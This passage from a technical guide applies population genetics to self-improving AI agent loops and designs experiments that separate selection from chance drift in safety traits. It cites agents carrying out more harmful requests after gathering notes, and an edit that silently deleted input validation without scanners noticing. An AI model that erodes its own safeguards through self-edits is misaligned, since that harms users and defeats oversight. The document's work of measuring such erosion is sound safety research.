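1. The candidates' true refusal rates have an inherited variance V_G. If the loop copies one random candidate, the copy's refusal rate differs from the expected rate by an amount with variance V_G.
2. If the loop picks N parents independently and gives each the same number of offspring, the offspring's average comes from N random draws. Averaging N independent draws divides the variance by N.
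3. Loops seldom treat parents so evenly, so geneticists replace N with the effective population size, N_e. This is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

variance of the mean's change per generation = V_G / N_e

*Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* (Lynch, 2018) uses this formula for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. Copied agents fit this case because each has a single parent. The formula doesn't include measurement error, so a noisy probe makes drift harder to see but doesn't increase it.

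If parent i supplies a share c_i of the offspring, the next generation's mean is an average weighted by those shares. Its variance is V_G times the sum of the squared shares, which gives:

N_e = 1 / Σc_i²

Four parents that supply equal shares of the offspring have an effective size of 4. If one supplies 70% and the others 10% each, the effective size is 1.9. For the earlier archive of agents that score 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's weights give an effective size of 2.6 over a large batch of offspring. If the 50% agent is the parent of the other three, the penalty for existing children raises this to 3.0, so it reduces drift as well as selection.

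One generation with few parents can cancel much of the benefit of several generations with many. The effective size over a series of generations is the harmonic mean of the effective sizes in each generation, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N_e. A loop that keeps ten equal parents for nine generations and then restarts from a single version has an effective size of 10/(0.9 + 1), or 5.3.

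A larger population slows drift only for a while. Lynch notes that without selection, inherited variance (V_G) often grows in proportion to the effective population size (N_e). If each round of edits in a loop adds a variance of V_M, V_G builds up towards N_e × V_M. The drift variance per generation, V_G / N_e, then approaches V_M whatever the population size. With four equal parents, this takes about ten generations. From then on, the loop drifts about as fast as one with a single incumbent, but it has more inherited variation for selection to act on.

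### The random walk of a single incumbent

A loop that keeps a single incumbent has an effective population size of one. Each new incumbent carries a new edit, which shifts safety by a random amount from the last incumbent's level. The shifts are independent, so their variances add, and after t generations the standard deviation of safety is the inherited spread times √t.

In the invented loop, the spread is 4 points, so 20 generations of random choice give a standard deviation of 4 × √20, or about 18 points. That is about twice the predicted response with 16 test items (8.8 points) and nearly as large as the predicted response with 256 items (20.6 points).

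Selecting on the score barely narrows this range. With a correlation of −0.3 between score and safety, even a perfect performance test would reduce the variance by less than 5%. Selection lowers the invented agent's refusal rate on average, but the rate would still rise in about 31% of runs with 16 items and 12% with 256. If safety were unrelated to the score, the refusal rate would still fall by at least 8.8 points in about 31% of runs.

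A steady-looking decline in safety is also weak evidence of selection, because drift can produce a trend over time even when the expected change in every generation is zero. *Increase in body size is correlated to warmer winters*, a study of birds, includes a drift model for this reason, in which each generation's change is a random draw with a mean of zero.

These figures assume that the loop replaces its incumbent every generation. In a loop that often keeps its incumbent, t should be the number of replacements rather than the number of rounds. With only two replacements, as in Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 items, drift still has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, several times the predicted response.

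### The signal-to-drift ratio

Dividing the predicted response by the standard deviation of drift shows how clearly selection would stand out in one run.

1. After t generations, the correlated response is t × i × h × r × the inherited spread in safety. As before, i is the selection intensity, h is the square root of the score's heritability and r is the inherited correlation between score and safety.
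2. The standard deviation of drift is √(t / N_e) × the inherited spread in safety.
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels the spread:

signal-to-drift ratio = i × h × r × √(t × N_e)

The spread cancels out of the ratio, so an editor that makes larger changes to safety increases the response and the drift in the same proportion. With a ratio of 2, drift alone would move safety at least as far as the predicted response, in either direction, in about 5% of runs. The ratio is negative for the invented loop, and the table gives its absolute value.

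| Test items | 5 generations | 20 generations | 80 generations | Generations for a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 332 |
| 64 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.67 | 115 |
| 256 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 2.31 | 60 |
| Unlimited | 0.69 | 1.38 | 2.76 | 42 |

No loop of 20 generations reaches 2, even with a perfect test. The assumptions behind the prediction would probably fail before the long runs in the table produced a conclusive result.

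Keeping more parents weakens selection but makes its effect on safety easier to predict. With 16 candidates, 16 test items and 20 generations, keeping only the best candidate gives a selection intensity of 1.77 and a ratio of 0.84. Keeping the best four as equal parents lowers the intensity to about 1.20 but raises the ratio to 1.14, assuming the same heritability.

Some real loops choose their survivors almost at random. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that learn to trade by rewriting their own stored instructions. Each time the loop chose an update, they tested every candidate on market episodes not used in the choice. The loop's own validation agreed with these held-out results only 57% of the time, and a stricter acceptance rule did no better. A loop whose validation barely identifies better candidates can't select strongly on anything that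 varies with true performance, but it still drifts as fast as any other loop.

### Eight agents and eight hundred

The size of a group of agents can determine whether chance or a weak bias decides the outcome. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (March 2026), Tanaka had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o agree on a name for an object. In each interaction, one agent proposed a name and another added it to its memory. There was no reward and no right answer. When the choice was between "Dog" and "Cat", groups of 8 settled on different names in different runs, while groups of 800 consistently settled on "Cat" because the agents were slightly biased towards it.

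Tanaka's explanation is that an agent may lean only slightly towards a name, but it has to say one name or the other. In a small group, an arbitrary early choice makes up a large share of what the others have seen, and they repeat it. In a large group, these accidents average out and the bias remains. Starting from an even split, the model predicts:

chance that the favoured name wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−mNh/α))

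Bias starts to outweigh luck when N, the number of agents, reaches around α/(mh), where m is the number of names in each message, h is the bias and α is how far a listener shifts towards each message it receives. With a hypothetical bias of 0.02, an α of 0.5 and one name per message, that threshold is 25 agents. The favoured name would then win 58% of the time among 8 agents and practically always among 800.

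Tanaka also tested the model's predictions about how quickly groups reach agreement, on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 in groups of 2 to 32. As predicted, the number of interactions needed rose roughly with the square of the group size, though each group size had only five runs.

The agents in this game had no scores and left no offspring, so the population size at which bias, rather than luck, starts to decide the outcome wouldn't be the same in a self-improvement loop. But in both, random copying eventually makes one variant universal. Tanaka warns that agreement among agents is not in itself evidence of collective reasoning. Likewise, an edit's presence in every surviving version of an agent is not in itself evidence that the loop selected for it.

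### Drift near 100%

The refusal rate of an agent that starts at 90% can rise by at most 10 points, so a standard deviation of 18 points can't be right. Measuring the steps in log-odds avoids this problem. At 90%, a spread of 4 points per step is about 0.44 in log-odds, so 20 random steps have a standard deviation of about 2. Roughly two-thirds of runs would then end with refusal rates between 55% and 98.5%. For an agent that starts at 99%, the same log-odds steps give a range of 93% to 99.9%.

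Averaging refusal rates across several runs can make chance look like selection against safety. If the random steps are symmetrical in log-odds, half of the runs that start at 90% will end above 90% and half below. But the average refusal rate will fall to about 80%, because rates can't exceed 100% and so have much more room to fall than to rise. Comparing medians or averaging the log-odds avoids this problem.

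### Mutation bias

Drift moves different runs in different directions and averages out over many of them, at least on the log-odds scale. Mutation bias, the average effect of the edits, pushes every run the same way, so averaging makes it easier to see. Mutation bias also doesn't depend on the effective population size.

Suppose again that the average edit lowers the invented agent's refusal rate by 0.5 points. Mutation bias and selection grow in proportion to the number of generations, while drift grows with its square root. In percentage points:

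| Generations | Selection, 16 items | Selection, 256 items | Mutation bias | Standard deviation of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | −2.2 | −5.2 | −2.5 | 8.9 |
| 20 | −8.8 | −20.6 | −10.0 | 17.9 |

With 16 items, mutation bias has a slightly larger effect than selection, and repeating the real loop any number of times would measure only their sum. Pilgrim and colleagues included neutral runs in their market experiment to separate the two effects.

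The clearest evidence of a mutation bias against safety comes from agents that store notes on completed tasks and consult them later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* compares seven models on three benchmarks before and after they gathered such notes from harmless tasks. There was no selection among versions of the agents. The rate at which they carried out harmful requests rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. If rises and falls were equally likely and the comparisons were independent, the probability of 21 rises would be about one in two million. The comparisons share models and benchmarks, so the true probability is higher, but drift is still a poor explanation.

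The researchers also checked whether longer prompts could explain the increase in harmful actions. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% of harmful requests without the notes, 51% with them, and 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced them. Notes on harmless tasks mostly describe how to get things done, and the researchers concluded that this makes agents more likely to act when they should refuse.

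Experiments on code show a weaker and less consistent bias. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, repeatedly asked GPT-4o to improve ten secure programs, each time giving it the latest version. The average number of vulnerabilities per program rose from 2.1 in the first round to 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, compared with 38 for requests for better security.

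In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 programs. After ten rounds of editing by GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains had more vulnerabilities than at the start. That figure alone doesn't establish a bias, because drift would also make some chains worse. The average change is more informative, and for serious vulnerabilities it was close to zero in three other models: +0.13 per program for GPT-5-Nano, −0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.13 for DeepSeek-V3. The bias therefore depends on the model and on what the researcher counts, so an estimate from one model may even have the wrong sign for another.

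None of these experiments selected among versions, so they can't show what selection would add. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* calls it an open question whether repeated selection for usefulness changes safety when the candidates are otherwise benign.

### Why the bias changes during a run

Shukla and colleagues began with programs that had passed several security checks, so the number of vulnerabilities could rise but could hardly fall. The same applies to any agent that starts out very safe, because an edit can reduce its safety in more ways than it can improve it.

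Lynch gives a model of such limited traits. Suppose that an agent's scaffold has room for 20 safety checks, and that each round of edits deletes an existing check with probability u and adds a missing one with probability v. If a share q of the checks is present, the average change in that share per round is:

change = v(1 − q) − uq = −(u + v) × (q − v/(u + v))

The bias therefore pulls the agent towards an equilibrium where it has a fraction v/(u + v) of the checks, and the pull weakens as the agent gets closer. If u is 2% and v is 1%, the equilibrium is one-third, or about 7 of the 20 checks. An agent that starts with all 20 loses 0.4 checks in the first round on average, and has about 14 left after 20 rounds. Under the same editor, an agent that starts with 5 tends to gain checks. A mutation bias measured on the first agent in a run may therefore overstate the later decline.

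Language models show a similar pull when they rewrite text. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed texts along chains of models, each working from the previous model's version. Properties of the texts moved towards particular levels, which the researchers call attractors. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, so the bias in one trait is a poor guide to the bias in another.

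*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan and colleagues, June 2026) found repetitive edits, which suggest that the pull can also limit drift. Across 50 wordings of the editing instruction, the typical chain passed through only about 10 different program structures, compared with 143 under random mutation. Many chains ended up alternating between the same few programs. If an editor keeps making and undoing the same change, its effects on safety won't accumulate like independent steps, and the random-walk formula will overstate the drift.

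The researchers then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each. Asking for "a small mutation" produced an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140. Repeats of the same wording gave similar counts, so the difference came from the instruction, not luck. Counts also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes kept its first structure throughout, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 225.

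The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, and the researchers analysed their structure, not their behaviour. The counts also don't show whether separate chains ended up with the same structures. The study is good evidence that a language model's edits are far from random, but it doesn't show whether those edits would raise or lower a refusal rate.

### Single large edits

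The random walk assumes many edits with effects of similar size. But one edit that removes a confirmation step could change the rate of unauthorised actions more than all the others combined. How far safety moves then depends mainly on whether that edit spreads to every version, which geneticists call fixation.

For an edit that starts in one member of a population of N, *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* gives the probability of fixation as:

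(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here s is the edit's relative advantage, so a version with s = 0.1 leaves about 10% more offspring than its rivals. If the edit doesn't change the number of offspring, the probability is 1/N.

| Advantage, s | Population of 4 | Population of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 33% | 18% |
| +0.01 | 26% | 2.3% |
| 0 | 25% | 1% |
| −0.01 | 24% | 0.3% |
| −0.1 | 18% | Less than one in a billion |

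The formula is accurate only for large populations and small advantages, so the figures for a population of 4 are rough, but they still show why small populations are bad at removing harmful edits. An edit is nearly neutral if s is well within the range from −1/N to +1/N, because chance then largely determines whether it spreads. An edit that reduces offspring by 10% is far outside this range in a population of 100 and practically never spreads, but in a population of 4 it is nearly neutral and spreads almost as often as a harmless one.

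Good edits also get lost by chance. According to *The Influence of Deleterious Mutations on Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, a useful mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole of a large population. At that rate, an edit with a 5% advantage would disappear about nine times out of ten.

With a single incumbent, fixation takes one generation, because every later candidate is a copy of the winner. If one of the invented loop's four candidates carries an edit that has no effect on the score, the edit has a 25% chance of being in the winner. If the edit adds 3 points of true performance, a substantial advantage, the chance rises to 50% with 256 test items but only to 35% with 16, where the outcome is still mostly luck.

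Suppose that 1% of the edits in the invented loop are unsafe in this way. If the loop chooses at random, each generation's winner has a 1% chance of carrying a new unsafe edit, and the chance of keeping at least one over 20 generations is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If unsafe edits always win, the loop will keep one whenever any of its 80 candidates has one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or 55%.

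| Effect of an unsafe edit on the score | Chance of keeping at least one in 20 generations |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Adds 3 points, 16 test items | 24% |
| Adds 3 points, 256 test items | 33% |
| Always wins | 55% |

Selection can therefore at most triple the risk, and a realistic advantage adds much less. With 16 candidates per generation instead of four, the risk under random choice would still be 18%, because the loop would still keep only 20 edits. But the upper limit would rise to 96%, because the loop would try 320 edits.

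A few damaging updates may explain a pattern in the trading experiments. Lin and colleagues tested whether agents kept an earlier skill while learning unrelated ones. With one update method, SkillOpt, performance fell in 21% of cases, compared with 24% for agents that never updated. But when it fell, the average loss was 5.6 points on the benchmark's scale, compared with 3.1 for the agents that never updated. If safety behaves the same way, most runs will look fine, a few will go badly wrong, and the standard deviation will be a poor guide to the worst cases.

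### Unsafe edits that ride along with useful ones

An unsafe edit can spread without raising the score if it is in a version that is selected for some other reason. Geneticists call this hitchhiking. *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* explains that harmful mutations in asexual populations can spread along with beneficial ones as long as the combined effect is positive. A copied agent likewise inherits harmful edits along with beneficial ones, because copying doesn't separate them as sexual reproduction can.

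Hitchhiking can happen within a single edit. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a model asked to simplify some code deleted the function that checked users' input before it reached a database. Automated security scanners reported no new problems. In a self-improvement loop, a deletion like that could accompany a real improvement in the same edit, and the score would reflect only the improvement.

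A hitchhiking edit ends up in the winning version because it happened to arrive with a useful edit. In another run, the same useful edit might arrive with a harmless edit or one that improves safety. Hitchhiking therefore adds to drift, unless mutation bias makes most of the accompanying edits unsafe. It differs from a correlated response, which requires higher-scoring candidates to be consistently less safe.

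*Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* describes mixed evidence from yeast on how much harm hitchhiking mutations do. In one experiment, asexual lines evolved lower fitness than sexual ones, and the researchers blamed harmful hitchhikers. In another, researchers measured 116 mutations from asexual lines and found that only about 3% were significantly harmful, while about 80% were neutral. Many of those counted as neutral may have done harm that was too small to detect individually but could add up.

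The neutral majority is less reassuring for AI agents. The yeast researchers measured growth, which was also what selection acted on. An edit to an agent can leave its coding score unchanged and still remove a safeguard, and selection on the score would not eliminate the edit.

Larger edits also raise the risk. If each edit in the invented loop bundled five separate changes, each with a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of keeping at least one unsafe change over 20 generations of random choice would rise from 18% to 63%.

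## Designing an experiment that separates selection from chance

To isolate the effect of selection on safety, a researcher can run the same loop with its usual rule for choosing survivors and with a random one, then compare the results. Each version needs many runs because safety can also drift by chance in any single run.

### Setting up the arms

Each version of the loop is one arm of the experiment, as in a clinical trial.

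1. In the selected arm, the loop runs as normal. The invented loop makes four candidates per generation and keeps the one with the highest score.
2. In the neutral arm, the same editor makes the same number of candidates, but the loop keeps one at random.
3. In the opposed arm, which is optional, the loop keeps the candidate with the lowest score.
4. Each arm has several independent runs, all starting from the same founder.
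5. A fixed safety probe, which no loop uses for selection, measures the founder and the final agent of every run.

Fruit-fly breeders have used the same design. *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity in Drosophila melanogaster* compares lines bred for resistance to alcohol, lines bred for sensitivity to it, and unselected controls.

It is best to save the agents and probe them all together at the end, in random order. Otherwise, a change in conditions, such as a new server or judge, can look like evolution. For the same reason, *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes* (Teotónio, Estes and colleagues, 2017) recommends raising worms in a shared environment before comparing them with their ancestors.

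| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Neutral arm minus founder | Mutation bias |
| Selected arm minus neutral arm | Selection on the score |
| Selected arm minus opposed arm | Selection in both directions combined |
| Spread among neutral runs | Drift plus measurement error |
| Repeated tests of the founder | Measurement error |

The averages should again be in log-odds.

Comparing the selected arm only with the founder would confuse the effect of selection with that of mutation bias. Teotónio and colleagues cite an experiment that selected worms for larger and smaller bodies, in which a mutation bias towards small bodies could explain the response.

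Leaving out the neutral arm means assuming that the trait would not have changed without selection, which is false if mutation is biased. Including it makes the comparison noisier, because its runs drift too. In simulations, Teotónio and colleagues found it much easier to detect a change from the ancestor than a difference from a control group. Nicholas (1980), in *Size of population required for artificial selection*, likewise shows that a breeding experiment can give a less variable result without a control.

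### Matching the edits and the turnover

The neutral arm has to accumulate edits as fast as the selected arm. Suppose the average edit lowers the refusal rate by 0.5 points, and a greedy loop replaces its incumbent only twice in 20 generations. Mutation bias would lower this loop's refusal rate by about 1 point. In a neutral arm that replaced its incumbent every generation, the rate would fall by 10 points, so greedy selection would appear to keep the refusal rate 9 points higher even if it had no effect.

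*A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) dealt with this problem in Echo, a simulated ecosystem, by giving each run a "neutral shadow". The shadow copies the real run's mutation rate and the timing and number of its births and deaths, but picks parents at random. For a greedy loop that replaced its incumbent in generations 3 and 9, the shadow would adopt a random candidate in those generations and keep its incumbent in the others.

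In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley compared a shadow with a model in which inherited differences had no effect on reproduction. The ages of the inherited types had the same distribution in both, as they should without selection. A researcher could test a self-improvement experiment in the same way, by giving the selected arm random scores and checking that it doesn't differ from the neutral arm.

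The neutral loop should also give the editor the same kind of information as the real loop. Edits in the DGM start from the logs of failed tasks, so a neutral version would still need to run the tasks and pass on the logs. If the real loop rejects candidates that crash, the neutral loop should too, or the difference between them will partly reflect selection for working code.

The selected and neutral arms can't be matched perfectly. As the selected agents improve, they fail different tasks from the neutral agents, which leads to different edits. If the agents edit themselves, the selected ones may also become better editors. The difference between the arms includes these indirect effects, which is appropriate if the question is how selecting on the score affects safety overall.

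### Counting runs instead of agents

Agents in the same run share ancestors, so they are not independent evidence. In eight of the ten runs of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. If that founder happened to have an unusual trait, most of its descendants could have it too. The researchers therefore used one average per run when testing for differences.

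Suppose a researcher does one selected run and one neutral run of the invented loop, then tests each final agent on 1,000 prompts. The measured difference between the agents has a standard error of about 1.3 points, but drift alone gives the true difference a standard deviation of about 25 points. Even if safety were unrelated to the score, a test that ignored drift would give a significant result about 92% of the time. Adding prompts would raise that rate, because it would shrink the standard error without reducing the variation from drift.

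Teotónio and colleagues likewise warn that treating differences between replicate populations as fixed overstates the amount of independent evidence, so the analysis should treat them as random.

*Artificial selection for nonreproductive host killing in a native parasitoid* describes an experiment with three selected and three control lines of wasps over seven generations. The researchers reasoned that drift was unlikely to move every selected line the same way relative to the controls. But with three lines of each kind, chance alone would put all the selected lines on one side of all the controls one time in ten. With four of each, this would happen one time in 35, so a test based only on ranking the runs needs at least four per arm to reach the usual 5% threshold. Each wasp line also had 200 animals, so drift was much more limited than in a loop that keeps a single incumbent.

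### Calculating the number of runs

The number of runs depends on the signal-to-drift ratio, which is the predicted response divided by the standard deviation of drift.

1. With n runs per arm, the standard error of the difference between two arms is √(2/n) times the standard deviation of drift.
2. For 80% power, the predicted difference must be about 2.8 times this standard error.
3. Dividing both by the standard deviation of drift gives ratio = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n:

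runs per arm = 15.7 / ratio²

After 20 generations, the invented loop's ratio is 0.49 with 16 test items and 1.15 with 256. The experiment therefore needs about 65 runs per arm with 16 items and 12 with 256, before allowing for measurement error. Writing out the ratio shows what determines these numbers:

runs per arm = 15.7 / (i² × h² × r² × t × N_e)

As before, i is the selection intensity, h² is the heritability of the score, r is the inherited correlation between score and safety, t is the number of generations, and N_e is the effective population size.

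| Version of the invented loop | Runs per arm, 16 items | Runs per arm, 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | 12 |
| 10 generations | 130 | 24 |
| 40 generations | 33 | 6 |
| Correlation of −0.15 | 261 | 47 |
| Correlation of −0.6 | 16 | 3 |
| 16 candidates, best one kept | 22 | 4 |
| 16 candidates, best four kept | 12 | 2 |

The smallest figures are slightly too low, because a few runs give only a rough estimate of the drift. One or two extra runs per arm would make up for this.

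Doubling the number of generations per run halves the number of runs needed, so the total stays at about 1,300 generations per arm with 16 items. Longer runs reduce only the amount of probing, since there are fewer final agents, and they depend more on the correlation staying constant.

The correlation is usually the least certain input, and halving it quadruples the number of runs needed. If a researcher assumes a correlation of −0.3 and the true value is −0.15, 65 runs per arm will detect the effect only about 29% of the time.

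A larger population also reduces the number of runs needed. With a 16-item performance test, for example, keeping four parents instead of one cuts it from 22 to 12. But the number of parents and the size of the test are part of the loop under study. If a developer's loop uses 16 items, an experiment with 256 would show what happens under stronger selection than the developer's loop applies. It would also require about three times as many item evaluations in total, despite having fewer runs.

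Greedy loops are much harder to study because they accept so few edits. With two replacements per run, the formula gives about 650 runs per arm, or fewer if the accepted edits have a larger advantage than the formula assumes.

To allow for measurement error, multiply the number of runs by:

1 + (measurement variance / drift variance)

A 100-prompt probe of an agent with a 90% refusal rate has a measurement variance of about 9 squared percentage points, compared with 320 from 20 generations of drift. Measurement error therefore raises the number of runs required only from 65 to 67, so extra prompts would add little. If the inherited spread in safety were 1 percentage point instead of 4, the drift variance would be 20, and the same probe would raise the requirement to 94 runs.

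Two arms of 65 runs each would cost about $2.9 million at the DGM's cost per run, so this design is realistic only for cheap loops.

Researchers should fix the number of runs in advance, because if they keep adding runs until a difference becomes significant, they will find many differences that aren't real. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) explains how to choose the number in reinforcement learning, where training the same algorithm again can give a very different result. In one of its examples, a difference between two algorithms was not significant with five runs of each but was significant with ten (p = 0.0037).

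### What an opposed arm adds

Selecting for low scores should move safety in the opposite direction from selecting for high scores. The gap between these two arms is then twice the gap between a selected and a neutral arm, with the same amount of drift. Nicholas shows that this halves the random variation relative to the response, so the experiment needs only a quarter as many runs, or about 16 per arm with 16 items. Mutation bias cancels if it affects both arms equally.

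The doubling assumes that selection works equally well in both directions, which is unlikely for AI agents. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a few rewrites were disastrous, and an opposed arm would tend to keep them. An agent that can barely function might refuse everything or nothing, for reasons unrelated to how the normal loop affects safety. Requiring a minimum score for candidates in every arm would reduce this problem.

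An opposed arm helps detect a link between score and safety, but estimating how much safety the normal loop loses still requires the neutral arm. With 16 runs in each of the three arms, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the selected and opposed arms, but only a 28% chance of detecting the difference between the selected and neutral arms.

### The simulated market

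Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment (October 2026) shows how a neutral arm changes the interpretation of a result. Over 25 rounds, twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions that involved multiplying five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. A wrong answer cost 500 units in the accuracy market, and each output token cost 1 unit in the token market.

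To replace a bankrupt agent, the loop picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rules or any feedback, so planning can't explain the results. All three conditions used the same ten sets of questions, one set per run.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lines left, of 20 | Share of agents from the largest line |
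|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

All four changes in the two markets were statistically significant between the first round and the last, but only three were significant when compared with the neutral runs. The exception was the rise in token use in the accuracy market. The neutral agents also wrote more by the end, and the remaining gap of 60 tokens could easily be chance (p = 0.21 after correction for multiple tests). Without the neutral runs, the whole rise would have looked like an effect of selection.

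In the token market, comparing final accuracy with the first round understates the effect of selection. Accuracy fell by 27 points over the run, but it ended 57 points below the neutral condition, where accuracy rose. If that rise reflects a real mutation bias, selection had to overcome the bias before accuracy could fall.

The neutral condition replaced two agents per round and the token market replaced 1.99 on average, but the accuracy market replaced only 0.74. The neutral runs therefore accumulated edits much faster than the accuracy market did, so any mutation bias probably contributed fewer than the neutral runs' 29 points to the accuracy market's 57-point gain. A separate shadow for each market, matched to its replacement rate, would have given a better estimate.

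The surviving lines also show the effect of selection. The token market kept far fewer founding lines than the neutral condition, although the two had almost the same turnover. The prompts also changed to suit each market. One in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", while prompts in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and check calculations.

Across 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral condition alone, so selection didn't create it. This correlation between measured behaviours may differ from the inherited correlation, because an agent that happens to write out more working on one question is also more likely to get it right, even if its prompt is no different from the others.

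The experiment measured accuracy, not safety traits such as refusals or unauthorised actions. The link between token use and accuracy was also already well known, whereas a coding score may have a much weaker link to safety. In the invented loop with 16 items, a correlation of −0.82 would reduce the number of runs needed per arm from 65 to about 9. Ten runs were enough to detect the collapse in accuracy, but an experiment of that size could easily miss a moderate effect on safety. Pilgrim and colleagues also used only one model and chose some settings after a pilot.

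### How much repeated runs differ

The power calculation relies on theory to predict how much runs will differ. The best measurements of this variation are of task performance. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran seven methods for improving agents a total of 1,030 times. They separated evaluation noise, which makes the same finished agent's score vary, from differences between the agents produced by separate runs. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 percentage points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

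Repeating the evaluation reduces only the first kind of variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point difference between two fixed agents takes about 9 evaluations of each. To compare improvement methods, a researcher has to repeat the whole loop. Zeng and colleagues found a median lead of 3.4 points in the published results they surveyed. They calculate that detecting a difference of that size takes about 5 runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench.

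They also found that common selection rules picked the better of two candidates only about half the time on Terminal-Bench. If a loop selects no better than chance, its selected arm is effectively a second neutral arm, and more runs won't reveal an effect on safety. A pilot can check for this by comparing the arms' performance on held-out tasks. In the invented loop with 16 items, this takes only about seven runs per arm, because selection acts directly on performance. If the selected arm performs no better than the neutral arm, there is little reason to run the full experiment.

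Some loops vary less from run to run. *RRSI* (2026) reports two independent runs of each of its searches, and their results differed by at most 1.8 points on any of nine sets of tasks. But two runs can agree by luck, and safety may vary between runs even when performance doesn't.

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) had models build a scaffold for playing unfamiliar games and then revise it twice. This produced 27 independent lineages, and every version was tested on 20 games that the models had received no feedback on. The average gain was 2.8 points on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 6.5 points or more. Detecting a 3-point gain would take 124 lineages.

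The experiment had no neutral arm, but each revision replaced its parent regardless of its score, so the average gain estimates mutation bias. Lehmann and Vahdati then calculated that keeping the best version of each lineage, judged by its score on five development games, would have raised the gain to 4.5 points. This is an easy way to study one round of selection because it reuses existing agents, but it can't show how selection would have changed later edits.

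### Memory and task order

Agents that learn from stored notes can diverge for another reason. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two note-taking methods, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, on web-browsing tasks. They ran each method three times under identical conditions and compared the results with three runs of an agent without memory.

The standard deviation between runs was higher with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons. For ReasoningBank on tasks involving the coding site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 7.8 points, compared with 4.4 without memory. On one set of 48 tasks, the gap reached 10.4 points.

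A standard deviation based on three runs is very imprecise. Even if memory had no effect on variation, it would appear to raise the standard deviation by more than half in about 31% of comparisons. Ye and colleagues found increases that large in 11 of 24 comparisons, or 46%. The comparisons also share runs without memory, so they aren't independent. The pattern was weaker with two other models, where ReasoningBank increased the standard deviation in 7 of 12 comparisons for one and 5 of 12 for the other. The evidence that runs differ a lot is stronger than the evidence that memory increases those differences.

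Three runs can also miss the best and worst results. Adding three more runs widened the gap between the best and worst ReasoningBank results on shopping tasks from 3.2 points to 8.0. The p-value for ReasoningBank's overall gain fell from 0.23 to 0.07, which is still not significant.

A chance event early in a run can have lasting effects. In one example, when a map website failed to load, an agent estimated the distance from coordinates and sometimes got the right answer. It saved this workaround as a note. The earlier the note appeared in a run, the more often the agent used it in later tasks. An early note that encouraged an agent to skip confirmation could spread in the same way.

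ReasoningBank's effect also depended on the order of the tasks. In the benchmark's default order, which begins with easier tasks, it improved the overall success rate by 1.5 points. In two shuffled orders, it lowered the rate by an average of 4.5 points. Better instructions and feedback for writing the notes recovered only 31% of the losses in the shuffled orders.

An experiment that uses a single task order may measure an effect specific to that order. If the selected and neutral arms use different orders, the order could also create a difference that looks like selection. To avoid both problems, a researcher can pair runs, one from each arm, and draw a new random order for each pair. Comparing the two runs within each pair then removes any effect of task order that they share.

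## Testing for selection in the logs of a finished run

Many developers run a loop once, with no neutral arm, and can't afford to repeat it. The finished run can still provide evidence of selection if its logs include the candidates that lost. In each generation, the loop could have kept one of those candidates instead of the winner.

### Which records to keep

The tests need the following for every candidate:

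- its parent and its generation
- whether it worked, whether the loop kept it and how many children it had
- its result on each test item
- its answer to each prompt in a safety probe

A developer who didn't measure safety during the run can measure it afterwards if the loop saved every version's files and the underlying model is still available.

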